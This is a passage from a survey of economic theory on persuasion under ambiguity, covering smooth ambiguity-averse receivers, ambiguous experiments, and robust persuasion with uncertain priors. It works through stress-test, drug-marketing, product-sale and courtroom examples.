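If φ is a straight line, the person is ambiguity neutral. A more concave φ means more ambiguity aversion, and as the aversion grows without limit, the value falls to the maxmin value of $40. Klibanoff and colleagues stress that the smooth formula separates the ambiguity a person perceives from their attitude to it. The one-half probabilities describe what the person knows about the urn, and φ describes how much the remaining doubt bothers them. In the maxmin formula, a wide set of distributions could reflect either poor information or great caution. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the smooth formula a new axiomatic foundation, with special attention to people who believe that enough data would reveal the true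 probabilities.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) contrasts smooth preferences with kinked ones. The smooth formula is differentiable everywhere, so greater ambiguity aversion changes behaviour in much the same way as greater risk aversion. In the persuasion game, differentiability lets Cheng and colleagues check whether a receiver will follow a plan by looking at small departures from it.

Their ambiguous experiment is a finite list of experiments π₁, …, π_K with probabilities p₁, …, p_K. Both players would use these probabilities if they were ambiguity neutral. The receiver values a plan f at

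φ⁻¹( Σ pₖ φ(R(πₖ, f)) ), with the sum running over experiments,

where R(πₖ, f) is the receiver's expected payoff under πₖ. The sender's formula has the same form, with its own payoffs and its own function ψ. The sender can again restrict messages to recommended actions, by the same argument as in the ex-ante game with maxmin players.

### The effective measure

Write Rₖ and Sₖ for the receiver's and the sender's payoffs from πₖ when the receiver follows the recommendations. The receiver's effective measure gives experiment k the weight

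eₖ = pₖ φ′(Rₖ) / Σ pⱼ φ′(Rⱼ), with the sum running over all experiments j.

Since φ is concave, φ′ is larger at low payoffs. The effective weights therefore shift toward the experiments that are worse for the receiver, and the shift is greater the more ambiguity-averse the receiver is. Each weight also depends on every experiment in the list, because changing one experiment changes the denominator for all of them.

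Cheng and colleagues prove that the receiver obeys the ambiguous experiment exactly when the single experiment Σ eₖπₖ is obedient. To see why, suppose the receiver moves slightly from obedience towards another plan f. The average of φ then changes in proportion to

Σ pₖ φ′(Rₖ) [R(πₖ, f) − Rₖ],

which is a positive number times the payoff change that the same move would bring under Σ eₖπₖ. If no small move helps under that single experiment, none helps under the ambiguous one. Large moves can't help either, because the receiver's objective is concave in the plan.

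The same weights solve the updating problem, because the recommended action is still optimal after the message arrives if the receiver applies Bayes' rule with eₖ in place of pₖ. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019) show a more general result in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*: the strategies that remain optimal throughout a game are those that are optimal under a particular generalisation of Bayesian updating.

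The effective measure gives every experiment on the list some weight, while a maxmin receiver can put all the weight on the worst one. When the regulator pairs full revelation with the best single stress test, a maxmin investor obeys at any odds, but an investor with smooth preferences never does. The best single test already reveals the banks' health with probability 3/4, the most the investor will tolerate, so any effective weight on full revelation pushes the probability above that limit.

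### The stress test with a moderate investor

The regulator can still use full revelation together with the empty test. The best single test combines them with known probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so the investor obeys the ambiguous pair as long as the effective weight on full revelation is at most 3/4.

Suppose the regulator is ambiguity neutral and the investor has φ(x) = ln(x + 5). The slope is 1/(x + 5), which equals 1/6.5 at the payoff of 3/2 from full revelation and 1/5.5 at the payoff of 1/2 from the empty test. If full revelation has probability p, its effective weight is

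(p/6.5) / (p/6.5 + (1 − p)/5.5) = 11p / (13 − 2p).

Setting this equal to 3/4 gives 44p = 39 − 6p, so p = 39/50. The regulator's payoff is 0.78 × 3/2 + 0.22 × 1/2 = 1.28, compared with 1.25 from the best single test. The investor values the pair at about 1.265, so both players gain.

If the probability were known to be 0.78, the investor would speculate after every defensive recommendation, because speculating would earn 1.34 on average and obeying only 1.28. Ambiguity makes speculation less attractive because its payoff varies more, from 2 under full revelation to −1 under the empty test. Its value under φ is about 1.19.

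The regulator can't raise p above 0.78 because the investor would then be willing to speculate with a small probability after a defensive recommendation. If the investor had to choose between always and never speculating, the regulator could raise p to about 0.81.

The regulator gains more when the investor is more ambiguity-averse. In the table, the pair of tests stays the same, and full revelation has the highest probability that the investor accepts.

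| Investor's φ(x) | Probability of full revelation | Regulator's payoff | Investor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (neutral) | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| ln(x + 5) | 0.780 | 1.280 | 1.265 |
| −e^(−x) | 0.891 | 1.391 | 1.328 |
| −e^(−3x) | 0.984 | 1.484 | 1.410 |

As ambiguity aversion grows without limit, both payoffs approach 3/2. But an exactly maxmin investor values the same pair at only 1/2, so the investor's payoff drops abruptly at the limit.

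Cheng and colleagues show that with φ(x) = ln(x + 5), no other ambiguous experiment gives the regulator more than 1.28. Their method resembles the concave closure of Bayesian persuasion, but it splits experiments instead of beliefs. For a target payoff t and a neutral sender, it looks for the largest value of

Σ eₖ (Sₖ − t) / φ′(Rₖ)

over all lists whose weighted average Σ eₖπₖ is obedient. If this maximum is positive, the sender can get more than t, and at the sender's best payoff the maximum is zero. In the stress test with t = 1.28, the pair gives 3/4 × 0.22 × 6.5 − 1/4 × 0.78 × 5.5 = 0. For problems that are harder to solve by hand, the September 2025 version suggests testing one target after another, each time halving the range that could contain the answer.

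### Pareto-ranked splittings

The stress test works because both players prefer full revelation to the empty test, provided the investor follows the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues call two such experiments Pareto-ranked. A Pareto-ranked splitting of an experiment π is a weighted average of two Pareto-ranked experiments, π = λπ_H + (1 − λ)π_L, where both players prefer π_H to π_L.

Suppose the sender's best single experiment has such a splitting, with receiver payoffs R_H and R_L. The sender can leave open which of π_H and π_L will run, and give π_H the probability

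κ = λφ′(R_L) / [λφ′(R_L) + (1 − λ)φ′(R_H)].

The effective weight on π_H is then λ, so the receiver obeys. If φ is strictly concave, φ′(R_L) is larger than φ′(R_H), so κ is larger than λ. A neutral sender gains because it can run the better experiment more often than it could without ambiguity.

A short calculation shows why the ranking matters. For any obedient list, a neutral sender's payoff exceeds its payoff from the single experiment Σ eₖπₖ by

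Cov(Sₖ, 1/φ′(Rₖ)) / Σ eₖ/φ′(Rₖ),

where the covariance uses the effective weights. Since 1/φ′ rises with the receiver's payoff, the sender gains if the two players like the same experiments and loses if they like opposite ones. In the stress test, the covariance is 3/16 and the denominator is 6.25, so the gain is 0.03.

The receiver also gains from every Pareto-ranked splitting of an obedient experiment if φ is strictly concave. Let R\* be the receiver's payoff from that experiment. By concavity, φ(Rₖ) − φ(R\*) is at least φ′(Rₖ)(Rₖ − R\*). Averaging with the probabilities pₖ makes the right-hand side proportional to Σ eₖ(Rₖ − R\*), which is zero because the payoffs Rₖ average to R\* under the effective weights eₖ. The ambiguous pair is therefore worth at least R\* to the receiver, and strictly more if φ is strictly concave.

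The extra weight on full revelation raises the investor's average payoff by 0.03, and the investor's dislike of ambiguity offsets 0.015 of that gain. Cheng and colleagues show that for small symmetric splittings the gain is always about twice the loss from ambiguity. An ambiguity-neutral investor would get only 1.25 from the regulator's best test. Ambiguity aversion benefits the investor here because it makes the investor less tempted to exploit an informative test, so the regulator can provide one more often.

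### A sender who is more cautious than the receiver

A sender that dislikes ambiguity must weigh the extra use of π_H against its own discomfort. Cheng and colleagues measure the discomfort by a probability premium, the increase in the probability of π_H above λ that would make the sender indifferent between the ambiguous pair and the single experiment. If the sender's payoffs are S_H and S_L from the pair and S\* from the single experiment, the premium is

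ρ = [ψ(S\*) − λψ(S_H) − (1 − λ)ψ(S_L)] / [ψ(S_H) − ψ(S_L)].

The sender gains from this pair exactly when ρ is less than κ − λ.

In one example, the investor in the stress test has φ(x) = (x + 4)^(1/2) and the regulator has the more concave ψ(x) = (x + 4)^(1/4). The investor's ambiguity aversion lets the regulator raise the probability of full revelation by 0.018, from 0.75 to 0.768. The regulator gains because it needs an increase of only 0.014 to make up for the ambiguity. The investor's premium for the ambiguity is 0.009, so the regulator is also more averse by this measure.

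This gain is therefore different from Cheng's ambiguity premium of 2021, which came from the sender's greater tolerance of ambiguity. The sender still needs some tolerance, because its probability premium approaches 1 − λ as its aversion grows without limit, and κ − λ is always smaller than 1 − λ because κ < 1. For any given sender with smooth preferences, the premium stays below 1 − λ, so the sender gains if the receiver is averse enough to bring κ sufficiently close to 1.

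### What every gain requires

The sender can gain only if the receiver is not ambiguity neutral and some obedient experiment has a Pareto-ranked splitting. To prove this, Cheng and colleagues take an optimal list that beats the Bayesian benchmark and average it twice, using the probabilities pₖ to get π and the effective weights eₖ to get π\*.

The experiment π\* is obedient, so the sender's payoff from it can't exceed the benchmark. If the receiver followed π, the sender's payoff would be above the benchmark, because averaging the experiments removes ambiguity and the sender is either averse or neutral to ambiguity. The receiver's payoff is also higher from π than from π\*, since the effective weights are larger on the experiments that are worse for the receiver. Both players therefore prefer π to π\*, although the receiver would not obey π.

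The two averages send the same recommendations in each state, so moving slightly from π\* directly away from π keeps every probability nonnegative. Both players like the resulting experiment less than π\*, and together with π it forms a Pareto-ranked splitting of π\*.

The obedient experiment in this condition need not be the sender's best one. In the variation of the stress test where the investor can hold cash, worth 1/2 to the investor in either state, the best single test always recommends cash if cash is now worth 1.27 to the regulator. The regulator cannot split this test, because any two tests that average to it must also always recommend cash. But if φ(x) = ln(x + 5), the regulator can still get 1.28 by using full revelation and the empty test.

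The sender may also need more than two experiments, which were always enough with a maxmin receiver and a neutral sender. Cheng and colleagues construct a game with two states and seven actions where the best single experiment gives a neutral sender a payoff of about 2.223. Three experiments give about 2.271, and a numerical search found no pair that beats the single experiment. They also prove that the sender never needs more than n(a − 1) + 1 experiments, where n is the number of states and a the number of actions. For the original stress test, this limit is five.

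### Why two actions are not enough

If the receiver has only two actions, no obedient experiment has the splitting that a gain requires. Call the actions a and b. A receiver who follows the recommendations of π gets the payoff from always taking b, plus

D(π) = Σ μ₀(ω) π(a|ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)], with the sum running over states.

If D(π) is negative, the receiver would do better to take b whenever π recommends a.

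The proof above produced an experiment π that the receiver would disobey and an experiment π\* that the receiver obeys. The receiver nevertheless prefers following π to following π\*. Suppose the receiver would disobey π after the recommendation a. Then D(π) is negative, while D(π\*) is at least zero because the receiver obeys π\*. Following π is therefore worse for the receiver than following π\*, which contradicts that preference. If the receiver would disobey after b, the same argument applies with the actions swapped.

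A receiver with two actions gets no benefit from a recommendation if they respond with the wrong one. With three actions, the receiver can pass up the best response and still benefit from the information. The investor who accepts a defensive recommendation under full revelation gives up the profit from speculation but learns when to choose growth.

The prosecutor facing a judge and the company selling one of two drugs therefore gain nothing, however averse the judge or the physician is. The company in the three-drug example can gain by splitting its best single trial, which recommends the new drug with probability 3/4 when that drug is good, into two trials. One always recommends the new drug when it is good, the other never does, and both leave the recommendations for a poor drug unchanged. With φ(x) = ln(x + 5), the split raises the company's payoff from 0.5 to about 0.507.

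### Belief-threshold games

Cheng and colleagues identify a class of games where comparing payoffs can replace the slow search for splittings by hand. In a belief-threshold game, the receiver has a default action and n other actions, each suited to one state. Action i is best for the receiver when the probability of state i is at least a threshold Tᵢ, which is greater than 1/2. If no state reaches its threshold, the default is best. The sender gets vᵢ > 0 from action i in every state, and 0 from the default.

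These conditions determine the receiver's payoffs up to a scale factor kᵢ for each action. Compared with the default, action i gives the receiver

- kᵢ(1 − Tᵢ) more in state i,
- kᵢTᵢ less in every other state.

This description fits a seller with several products and a buyer who may walk away, or a lobbyist with several reforms to promote and a legislator who may keep the status quo.

Suppose the prior probabilities of the states that suit the n actions satisfy Σ μ₀(ωᵢ)/Tᵢ < 1, and the receiver is strictly ambiguity averse. A neutral sender then gains from ambiguity exactly when the ratio vᵢ/(kᵢTᵢ) differs between at least two actions. This ratio compares the sender's gain from an unsuitable action with the receiver's loss from it.

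For example, a seller has two products, A and B. With probability 1/2 neither suits the buyer, and each is the right one with probability 1/4. The buyer gets 1 from buying the right product, −3 from buying a wrong one, and 0 from buying nothing, and so buys a product when it is right with probability at least 3/4. Both products have k = 4 and T = 3/4, so the buyer's stakes are the same for each. The seller earns 2 from selling A and 1 from selling B.

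The condition on the prior holds, since 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1. The best single test always recommends the right product if there is one. If neither product is right, it recommends A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and no purchase otherwise. Each product then sells with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3 and is the right one in three out of four sales. The seller earns 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the buyer gets 0, the same as from never buying.

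The payoff ratios are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so the seller can gain. When neither product suits, a sale of A earns the seller twice as much as a sale of B and harms the buyer equally. Both players therefore benefit if the test replaces the unsuitable sales of B with slightly fewer unsuitable sales of A. The table shows a splitting that uses this, with the tests' recommendations when neither product suits.

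| Test | Recommends A | Recommends B | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single test | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Test that favours A | 3/10 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Test that favours B | 1/30 | 1/3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Running the last two tests with equal probability reproduces the best single test. If the buyer is ambiguity averse, the seller can run the test that favours A with probability above 1/2.

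If the seller earned 1 from either product, the ratios would be equal and no gain would be possible. The buyer's payoff is at most 2 minus three times the probability of a sale, because at most half of buyers have a right product to buy. To earn more than the benchmark of 2/3, the seller would have to sell with probability above 2/3, and the buyer would then do better to buy nothing.

The ratios differ for almost all payoffs when there are at least two products, but the gain may be very small. If the buyer has φ(x) = ln(x + 4), the seller can raise the probability of the test that favours A only from 0.5 to 0.506, for a payoff of 1.0006. If the buyer is much more ambiguity-averse, with φ(x) = −e^(−10x), the probability is 0.73 and the payoff is 1.023. Even with a maxmin buyer, the seller's payoff would be at most 13/12, or about 1.083. The gains are larger in the stress test because the two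 tests differ by a full unit of payoff for both players.

The condition on the prior also matters. Cheng and colleagues give an example where the sum is exactly 1 and the ratios differ, but the sender gains nothing. The best single test in that example never recommends the default, so it has no missed sales to trade against bad ones. More sales of the profitable product then always make the receiver worse off.

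### Receivers who abandon their plans

The buyer and the investor stick to the best ex-ante plan. To compare them with the receiver of the 2019 model, Cheng and colleagues introduce an inconsistent receiver, who has the same φ but evaluates again after each message. This receiver updates the probabilities of the states and the experiments by Bayes' rule, then applies φ to the expected payoff under each experiment. Unlike full Bayesian updating, this rule takes into account how likely each experiment was to send the message.

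They compare the two receivers in belief-threshold games that satisfy the condition on the prior and have one safe action, which gives the receiver the same payoff in every state. The sender gains from any inconsistent receiver who is ambiguity-averse enough if the safe action is not the default, but never gains from an inconsistent receiver if it is. Which action is safe doesn't affect the payoff ratios, so it doesn't affect the sender's gains from a consistent receiver.

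| Game | Safe action | Consistent receiver | Inconsistent receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs | brand, the company's favourite | no gain | gain if averse enough |
| Two products | no purchase, the default | gain | no gain |

In the two-drug game, the company can use the trials with swapped labels, each with probability 1/2. After either message, an inconsistent physician thinks the generic is equally likely to be certain to work or certain to fail. Prescribing the brand with probability b is then worth 3 − 2b if the generic works and b if it fails. With φ(x) = −e^(−cx), the physician's best choice is b = 1 − ln 2/(3c) when c is above 0.23. For c = 2, the company sells the brand with probability 0.88, compared with 3/4 under its best single trial. If the physician is only mildly averse to ambiguity, with c below about 0.92, the probability of a sale is below 3/4 and the company does better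 with the single trial.

An inconsistent buyer, by contrast, can't help the seller of two products. Buying nothing is worth 0 for certain, so ambiguity about a product only makes it less attractive. The buyer chooses A after a message only if A is the right product with probability at least 3/4 on average across the experiments. These averages must average to the prior of 1/4, so the seller can't sell A with probability above 1/3. The same limit applies to B, and the seller earns at most 1.

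The seller's splitting fails with an inconsistent buyer because that buyer judges the tests one message at a time. After a recommendation of A, the probability that A is the right product is 0.625 under the test that favours A and 0.94 under the test that favours B. The pessimistic buyer therefore puts extra weight on the test that favours A and refuses to buy A. A consistent buyer judges each test as a whole. The test that favours A is better overall because it never recommends B to someone who should buy nothing, so a pessimistic buyer who is consistent puts less weight on it.

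The swapped labels fail with a consistent physician, who sees that the synonyms hedge each other and prescribes the generic. Each construction relies on a kind of pessimism that only one of the two kinds of receiver has. The stress test is outside this class of games, and the same splitting can work there with either receiver. An investor who follows a defensive recommendation gets 1 under full revelation and 1/2 under the empty test, so both kinds of receiver put extra weight on the empty test.

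### What the sender must not know

The earlier result on informed senders covers consistent receivers with smooth preferences. The gains from such receivers therefore disappear if the sender learns in advance how the ambiguity will resolve and the receiver knows this. To get these gains, the regulator must commit before it observes the source of ambiguity.

The September 2025 version describes how banking rules could supply one. Regulators often let banks run parts of a stress test on their own models and data. A regulator could require a bank to use one model if some figure in its private data falls below a cut-off and another otherwise. If neither the regulator nor the investor knows much about that figure, neither knows which test will produce the published result. The regulator can change how likely each test is to be used by moving the cut-off.

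Cheng and colleagues cite a real rule of this form. In the 2023 European stress tests, banks had to assess how exchange rates affected their borrowers' creditworthiness only if their foreign-currency exposures exceeded certain thresholds. The rule shows that contingent instructions are practical, but not that regulators use them to create ambiguity. A supervisor who already has detailed data on the bank might also know the figure, and would then be in the informed sender's position.

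Setting a cut-off precisely is hard when people have little data about the figure, and the investor may not see the odds as the regulator intended. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gain survives small misperceptions of the ambiguous experiment or of the receiver's φ, provided that some obedient experiments lie off the boundary of the obedient set. The sender then has a range of ambiguous experiments that work and can choose one away from the boundary.

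The regulator has good reason to leave such a margin. If it aims for a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.78, its payoff falls only from 1.28 to 1.27, and the investor still obeys if they think the probability is 0.78. If it aims for 0.78 but the actual and perceived probability is 0.79, the investor speculates after one defensive recommendation in six. The regulator's payoff then drops to about 0.80, below the 1.25 it could have had without ambiguity.

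## Persuasion when beliefs are ambiguous from the start, 2016 to 2026

In nearly every model so far, the sender and the receiver agree on the probability of each state before any evidence arrives. But a prosecutor and a judge often won't agree. The judge may know too little to settle on one probability of guilt, or the prosecutor may not know what the judge believes. In both cases, the ambiguity is inherited rather than designed. Most studies of these cases allow the sender only a single experiment, which separates the effect of inherited ambiguity from that of ambiguity the sender creates.

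The courtroom example makes these studies comparable. The prosecutor thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge's prior lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The investigation returns the signal g for every guilty defendant and for a share x of innocent ones. If both sides held the prior 0.3, the prosecutor's best x would be 3/7 and the conviction rate would be 60 percent.

### One message, several beliefs

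Laclau and Renou (2016), in *Public persuasion*, study a sender who must give the same evidence to several receivers with different priors. If receiver j has the prior pⱼ and reaches the posterior qⱼ after message m, Bayes' rule says that

qⱼ(ω)/pⱼ(ω) = π(m|ω) / (probability of m according to receiver j).

The numerator on the right is the same for everybody. So the ratios of posterior to prior, listed state by state, are proportional across receivers, a condition that Laclau and Renou call collinearity. Once the sender has chosen a posterior q₁ for receiver 1, everyone else's posterior follows:

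qⱼ(ω) = pⱼ(ω) r(ω) / Σ pⱼ(ω′) r(ω′), where r(ω) = q₁(ω)/p₁(ω) and the sum runs over states ω′.

The sender can still split one receiver's prior into any posteriors that average back to it, as in Bayesian persuasion, but that choice determines the other receivers' posteriors. With two states, a message multiplies every receiver's odds by the same factor. Suppose two jurors have priors of guilt of 0.2 and 0.4, or odds of 1/4 and 2/3. Evidence that raises the first juror's probability to 1/2 multiplies both jurors' odds by four, so the second juror's odds become 8/3, a probability of 0.73. For the same reason, one speech can't make a politician seem further right than some voters had believed and further left than others had.

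Several jurors with one prior each can represent one receiver with several priors. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, points out that persuading jurors who must all agree is the same problem as persuading a single receiver whose prior is chosen, after each message, to hurt the sender most. The sender's payoff then depends only on the posterior of one reference juror, and the concave closure of this payoff function again gives the sender's best payoff. In the courtroom example, the juror with the prior 0.2 is the hardest to persuade and convicts after g only if 0.2 ≥ 0.8x. This lowers x from 3/7 to 1/4, and the conviction rate from 60 percent to 0.3 + 0.7/4, or 47.5 percent.

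### A judge who can't settle on a prior

A single judge with an interval of priors may behave differently from the most sceptical juror. *Persuasion under ambiguity* (Hedlund, Kauffeldt and Lammert, 2021) analyses this case with two states and two actions. The sender has one prior. The receiver has α-maxmin preferences (α is again the weight on the worst case), applies full Bayesian updating, and chooses an action after the message, without randomising.

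Suppose the judge is a pure maxmin chooser (α = 1) who gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. After g, the probability of guilt lies between a and b. Convicting is worth a, its worst case, and acquitting is worth 1 − b, so the judge convicts if a + b ≥ 1. The odds of guilt after g are the prior odds divided by x, and a + b equals 1 exactly when the odds at the two ends multiply to 1. The largest x that the judge accepts is therefore the geometric mean of the prior odds:

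x = √(1/4 × 2/3) = 0.408.

The conviction rate is 58.6 percent, compared with 60 percent in the Bayesian case. The other message still proves innocence, so no ambiguity remains when the judge acquits.

The judge is harder to persuade because of Bayes' rule, not caution. At the old x of 3/7, Bayes' rule turns the prior range of 0.2 to 0.4 into a posterior range of 0.368 to 0.609, whose midpoint is 0.489, just below 0.5. Hedlund and colleagues' formula gives the same x for every α in this example, so even a judge who weighs the best and worst cases equally convicts less often.

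Caution matters when the two verdicts are not equally exposed to the facts. Hedlund and colleagues call the difference that the state makes to an action's payoff the action's sensitivity. Let Δ₁ be how much more a conviction is worth if the defendant is guilty than if innocent, Δ₀ how much more an acquittal is worth if the defendant is innocent than if guilty, and L the judge's loss from convicting an innocent defendant. When Δ₀ and Δ₁ are both positive, a maxmin judge convicts if

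Δ₁a + Δ₀b ≥ L.

A high Δ₀ gives more weight to b, the end of the range that favours the prosecutor. The three judges below would all convict at a 1/2 probability of guilt if they were Bayesians.

| Judge | Convict: guilty, innocent | Acquit: guilty, innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Afraid of acquitting | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 |
| Afraid of convicting | 2, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 |

Hedlund and colleagues' formula for the optimal experiment gives these conviction rates, in percent, as the range of priors widens around 0.3:

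| Judge's priors | Even-handed | Afraid of acquitting | Afraid of convicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 58.6 | 63.8 | 54.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 45.2 |
| 0.05 to 0.55 | 47.8 | 66.0 | 38.7 |
| 0.01 to 0.59 | 38.4 | 65.4 | 32.0 |

Ambiguity helps the prosecutor only with the judge who is afraid of acquitting. The conviction rate peaks when the priors range from about 0.07 to 0.53. With a wider range, the effect of Bayes' rule outweighs the judge's caution and the rate falls. Hedlund and colleagues prove more generally that greater pessimism helps the sender if the sender's preferred action is the less sensitive one and hurts the sender if it is the more sensitive one. A sender who gains from ambiguity may do best with a particular amount of it.

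The physician choosing between two drugs is an extreme case, because the brand is worth 1 whatever happens. If the physician thinks the generic is ineffective with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, only the 0.6 affects the choice. The company can then send its unfavourable report on the generic in three quarters of the cases where the generic works, which raises the probability of selling the brand from 3/4 to 7/8. The company gains without creating any ambiguity, for the same reason as in the 2019 model.

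These results depend heavily on the ban on coin tosses. A coin toss gives the even-handed judge 1/2 whether or not the defendant is guilty, which is better than convicting whenever a is below 1/2. If the judge may toss a coin after the message, the prosecutor does best to set x = 1/4, and the conviction rate is 47.5 percent, as with the two jurors.

*Persuading a pessimist* (Nikzad, 2021) studies a maxmin receiver when states and actions have a natural order. Signals in practice tend to have two simple features: they sort the states into intervals, as exam grades do, and they never recommend a lower action in a higher state. Earlier work gave conditions under which such signals are optimal for Bayesian receivers.

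An extreme case suggests why pessimism and simple signals go together. A project pays an investor 0, 1 or 2, and the sender thinks these are equally likely. A safe alternative pays 1.6. A Bayesian investor with the same prior would accept a recommendation that always comes in state 2 and comes two thirds of the time in state 1, because the average payoff is then (2 + 2/3)/(1 + 2/3) = 1.6. The sender gets the investment with probability 5/9. A maxmin investor who rules out no prior at all values a recommended project at its payoff in the worst state in which the recommendation could have been made. If a recommendation can come in state 0 or 1, however rarely, this investor values the project at no more than 1 and refuses. The sender can then do no better than report truthfully whether the state is 2, which is a simple cutoff with no randomisation, and gets the investment with probability 1/3.

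### A prosecutor who doesn't know the judge

In the next group of models, the receivers are ordinary Bayesians and the sender has maxmin preferences. In Kosterina's model, the sender has her own prior, knows only that the receiver's prior lies in a given set, and judges each experiment by the prior in that set that is worst for her. For example, courts often assign judges at random, so a prosecutor may have to collect evidence before knowing who will hear the case.

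With two states this adds little, because a lower prior of guilt leads to a lower posterior after every message. The lowest prior is therefore the worst for the prosecutor whatever the experiment, and she acts as if the judge's prior were known to be 0.2. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, had already solved this problem, in which the priors differ but are known. She sets x = 1/4 and expects a conviction rate of 47.5 percent.

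With three states, the worst prior depends on the experiment. Kosterina's example also has the states 0, 1 and 2 and a receiver who acts if the expected state is at least 1.6. The receiver's prior puts half its weight on state 2 and the other half either all on state 1 or all on state 0. An experiment that pools states 1 and 2 makes the first prior the worst, and one that pools states 0 and 2 makes the second the worst. If a single message must persuade a receiver with either prior, the sender can send it with probability at most 2/3 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 0. Each limit equals 0.4 divided by the state's distance from 1.6.

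Kosterina proves that this pattern holds more widely. Let the states fill an interval, let the receiver act if the expected state is at least w\*, and let the receiver's prior be any distribution that puts at least (1 − a)g(ω) on each state ω, where g is a reference distribution. A higher a means a more ignorant sender. The best experiment always recommends the action above w\*. Below w\*, it does so with probability

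min { c/(w\* − ω), 1 }

in the states where fₛ(ω) / [g(ω)(w\* − ω)] exceeds a cut-off, with fₛ the sender's own prior, and never in the other states. So the sender includes a low state if she thinks it likely, if the receiver's loss from acting in it is small, or if she knows little about the weight the receiver gives it.

The hyperbola c/(w\* − ω) comes from the way people average. Suppose the receiver's prior must put 1 − a on a good state h and can put the remaining a on any single bad state ω. If the message always comes in state h and comes with probability s in state ω, the expected state after it is at least w\* only if

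s ≤ (1 − a)(h − w\*) / [a(w\* − ω)].

If s exceeds this bound in any bad state, the prior that puts a on that state makes the receiver refuse.

With a known common prior, the best experiment recommends the action in every state above a cut-off, which lies below w\*, and in no state below the cut-off. An ignorant sender persuades in more states but less often in each. In the courtroom example, some judges may therefore convict completely innocent defendants whom the prosecutor would not have tried to convict if she had known the judge's prior. Kosterina also finds that the receiver is better off with an ignorant sender than with one who knows the receiver's prior exactly, which is a reason to tell prosecutors little about their judges. But between these extremes, more ignorance can help or hurt the receiver, and sometimes it hurts both sides.

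Her proof needs a rich enough set of priors because the usual reduction to recommendations fails here. In the three-state example with just two priors, if the sender believes that states 0 and 1 are equally likely and state 2 is impossible, the single persuasive message is worth 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 11/24 to her. She can do better by sending one message in state 0, another in state 1, and each half the time in state 2. A receiver who rules out state 0 acts on the first message, and one who rules out state 1 acts on the second, so the sender gets 1/2 from either receiver. This scheme fails if the receiver may also hold the average of the two priors. With that prior, the expected state is 1 after the first message and 1.5 after the second, and the receiver never acts.

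The trick would not have helped the sender in Laclau and Renou's unanimous committee, because no message persuades both members. In that committee the worst prior may change from message to message, while Kosterina's receiver has a single prior that the sender does not know.

### A judge with other sources

The judge may instead share the prosecutor's prior of 0.3 but also hear evidence from elsewhere. In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Hu and Weng (2018) study a sender who knows only the range of the receiver's possible private beliefs. These beliefs must average to the common prior, and the sender assumes the worst distribution that meets this condition.

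Let φ(p) be the sender's expected payoff from an experiment if the receiver's private belief is p. Among the distributions of private beliefs that average to the prior, the worst for the sender is the one with the lowest average φ(p). That average equals the value at the prior of the largest convex function that lies nowhere above φ on the permitted range. The imagined adversary splits beliefs as the sender does in the 2011 method, but to reach the lowest average instead of the highest.

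A prosecutor who uses the best ordinary investigation takes a large risk. With x = 3/7, the message g persuades the judge only if the judge's private belief is at least 0.3. If outside evidence usually lowers that belief to just under 0.3 and in rare cases shows guilt, the conviction rate is close to zero. Hu and Weng show that a small adjustment is enough when the outside evidence is weak. If private beliefs stay between 0.29 and 0.31, setting x = 0.29/0.71 persuades the judge at every belief in that range, and the conviction rate is still 58.6 percent. In general, the sender's loss vanishes as the range shrinks, provided each action the receiver might take is the unique best one at some belief.

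At the other extreme, the sender thinks the receiver might know anything. Hu and Weng prove that full disclosure is then optimal for any states, actions and payoffs. The receiver might already know the state, and then no experiment would change the outcome. So no experiment can guarantee the sender more than the payoff from a fully informed receiver, and full disclosure guarantees that payoff. In the prosecutor example, the prosecutor then convicts only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

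When private beliefs lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the prosecutor's best strategy depends on the common prior. If the prior is below about 0.36, she targets the most doubtful judge, whose belief is 0.2. At a prior of 0.3, for example, she sets x = 1/4 and has a 47.5 percent chance of conviction whatever the judge has learned. Above 0.36, the most doubtful judges are rare enough that she does better not trying to persuade them. At a prior of 0.38, Hu and Weng's formulas imply that she should ignore judges with private beliefs below about 0.255 and produce findings of many different strengths, the weaker of which persuade only judges with higher private beliefs. This guarantees a 59 percent chance of conviction, compared with 53.5 percent from targeting the most doubtful judge.

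| What is ambiguous | Share of innocent defendants with g | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.429 | 60.0% |
| The even-handed maxmin judge's own prior, 0.2 to 0.4, no coin tosses | 0.408 | 58.6% |
| The prosecutor's knowledge of the judge's prior, 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.250 | 47.5% |
| The judge's private belief, 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.250 | 47.5% |
| The judge's private belief, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | 30.0% |

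A prosecutor's own ambiguity about the judge lowers her payoff much more than the judge's ambiguity about the defendant does, because a maxmin prosecutor has to persuade the judge even at the worse end of the range, while a maxmin judge balances the two ends.

Full disclosure is sometimes only one of many experiments that give the sender the highest worst-case payoff. In a 2022 model by Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, the sender prefers whichever of these experiments does best under a baseline conjecture about the receiver.

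How much this changes depends on the example. Suppose that in the three-drug example, where the physician's old drug is worth 2, the company earns 1 from the old drug and nothing from the other two. An informed physician never prescribes the old drug, so the company's guaranteed payoff is zero under every experiment. If the company's baseline conjecture is that the physician hears nothing else, it should reveal nothing, and it then expects to sell the old drug for certain. The prosecutor, however, has to disclose everything, whatever her conjecture, if other evidence can depend on her message. Any finding that leaves the judge in doubt lowers the prosecutor's guarantee below 30 percent. For example, after a finding that puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, further evidence could leave the judge just below 0.5 almost every time.

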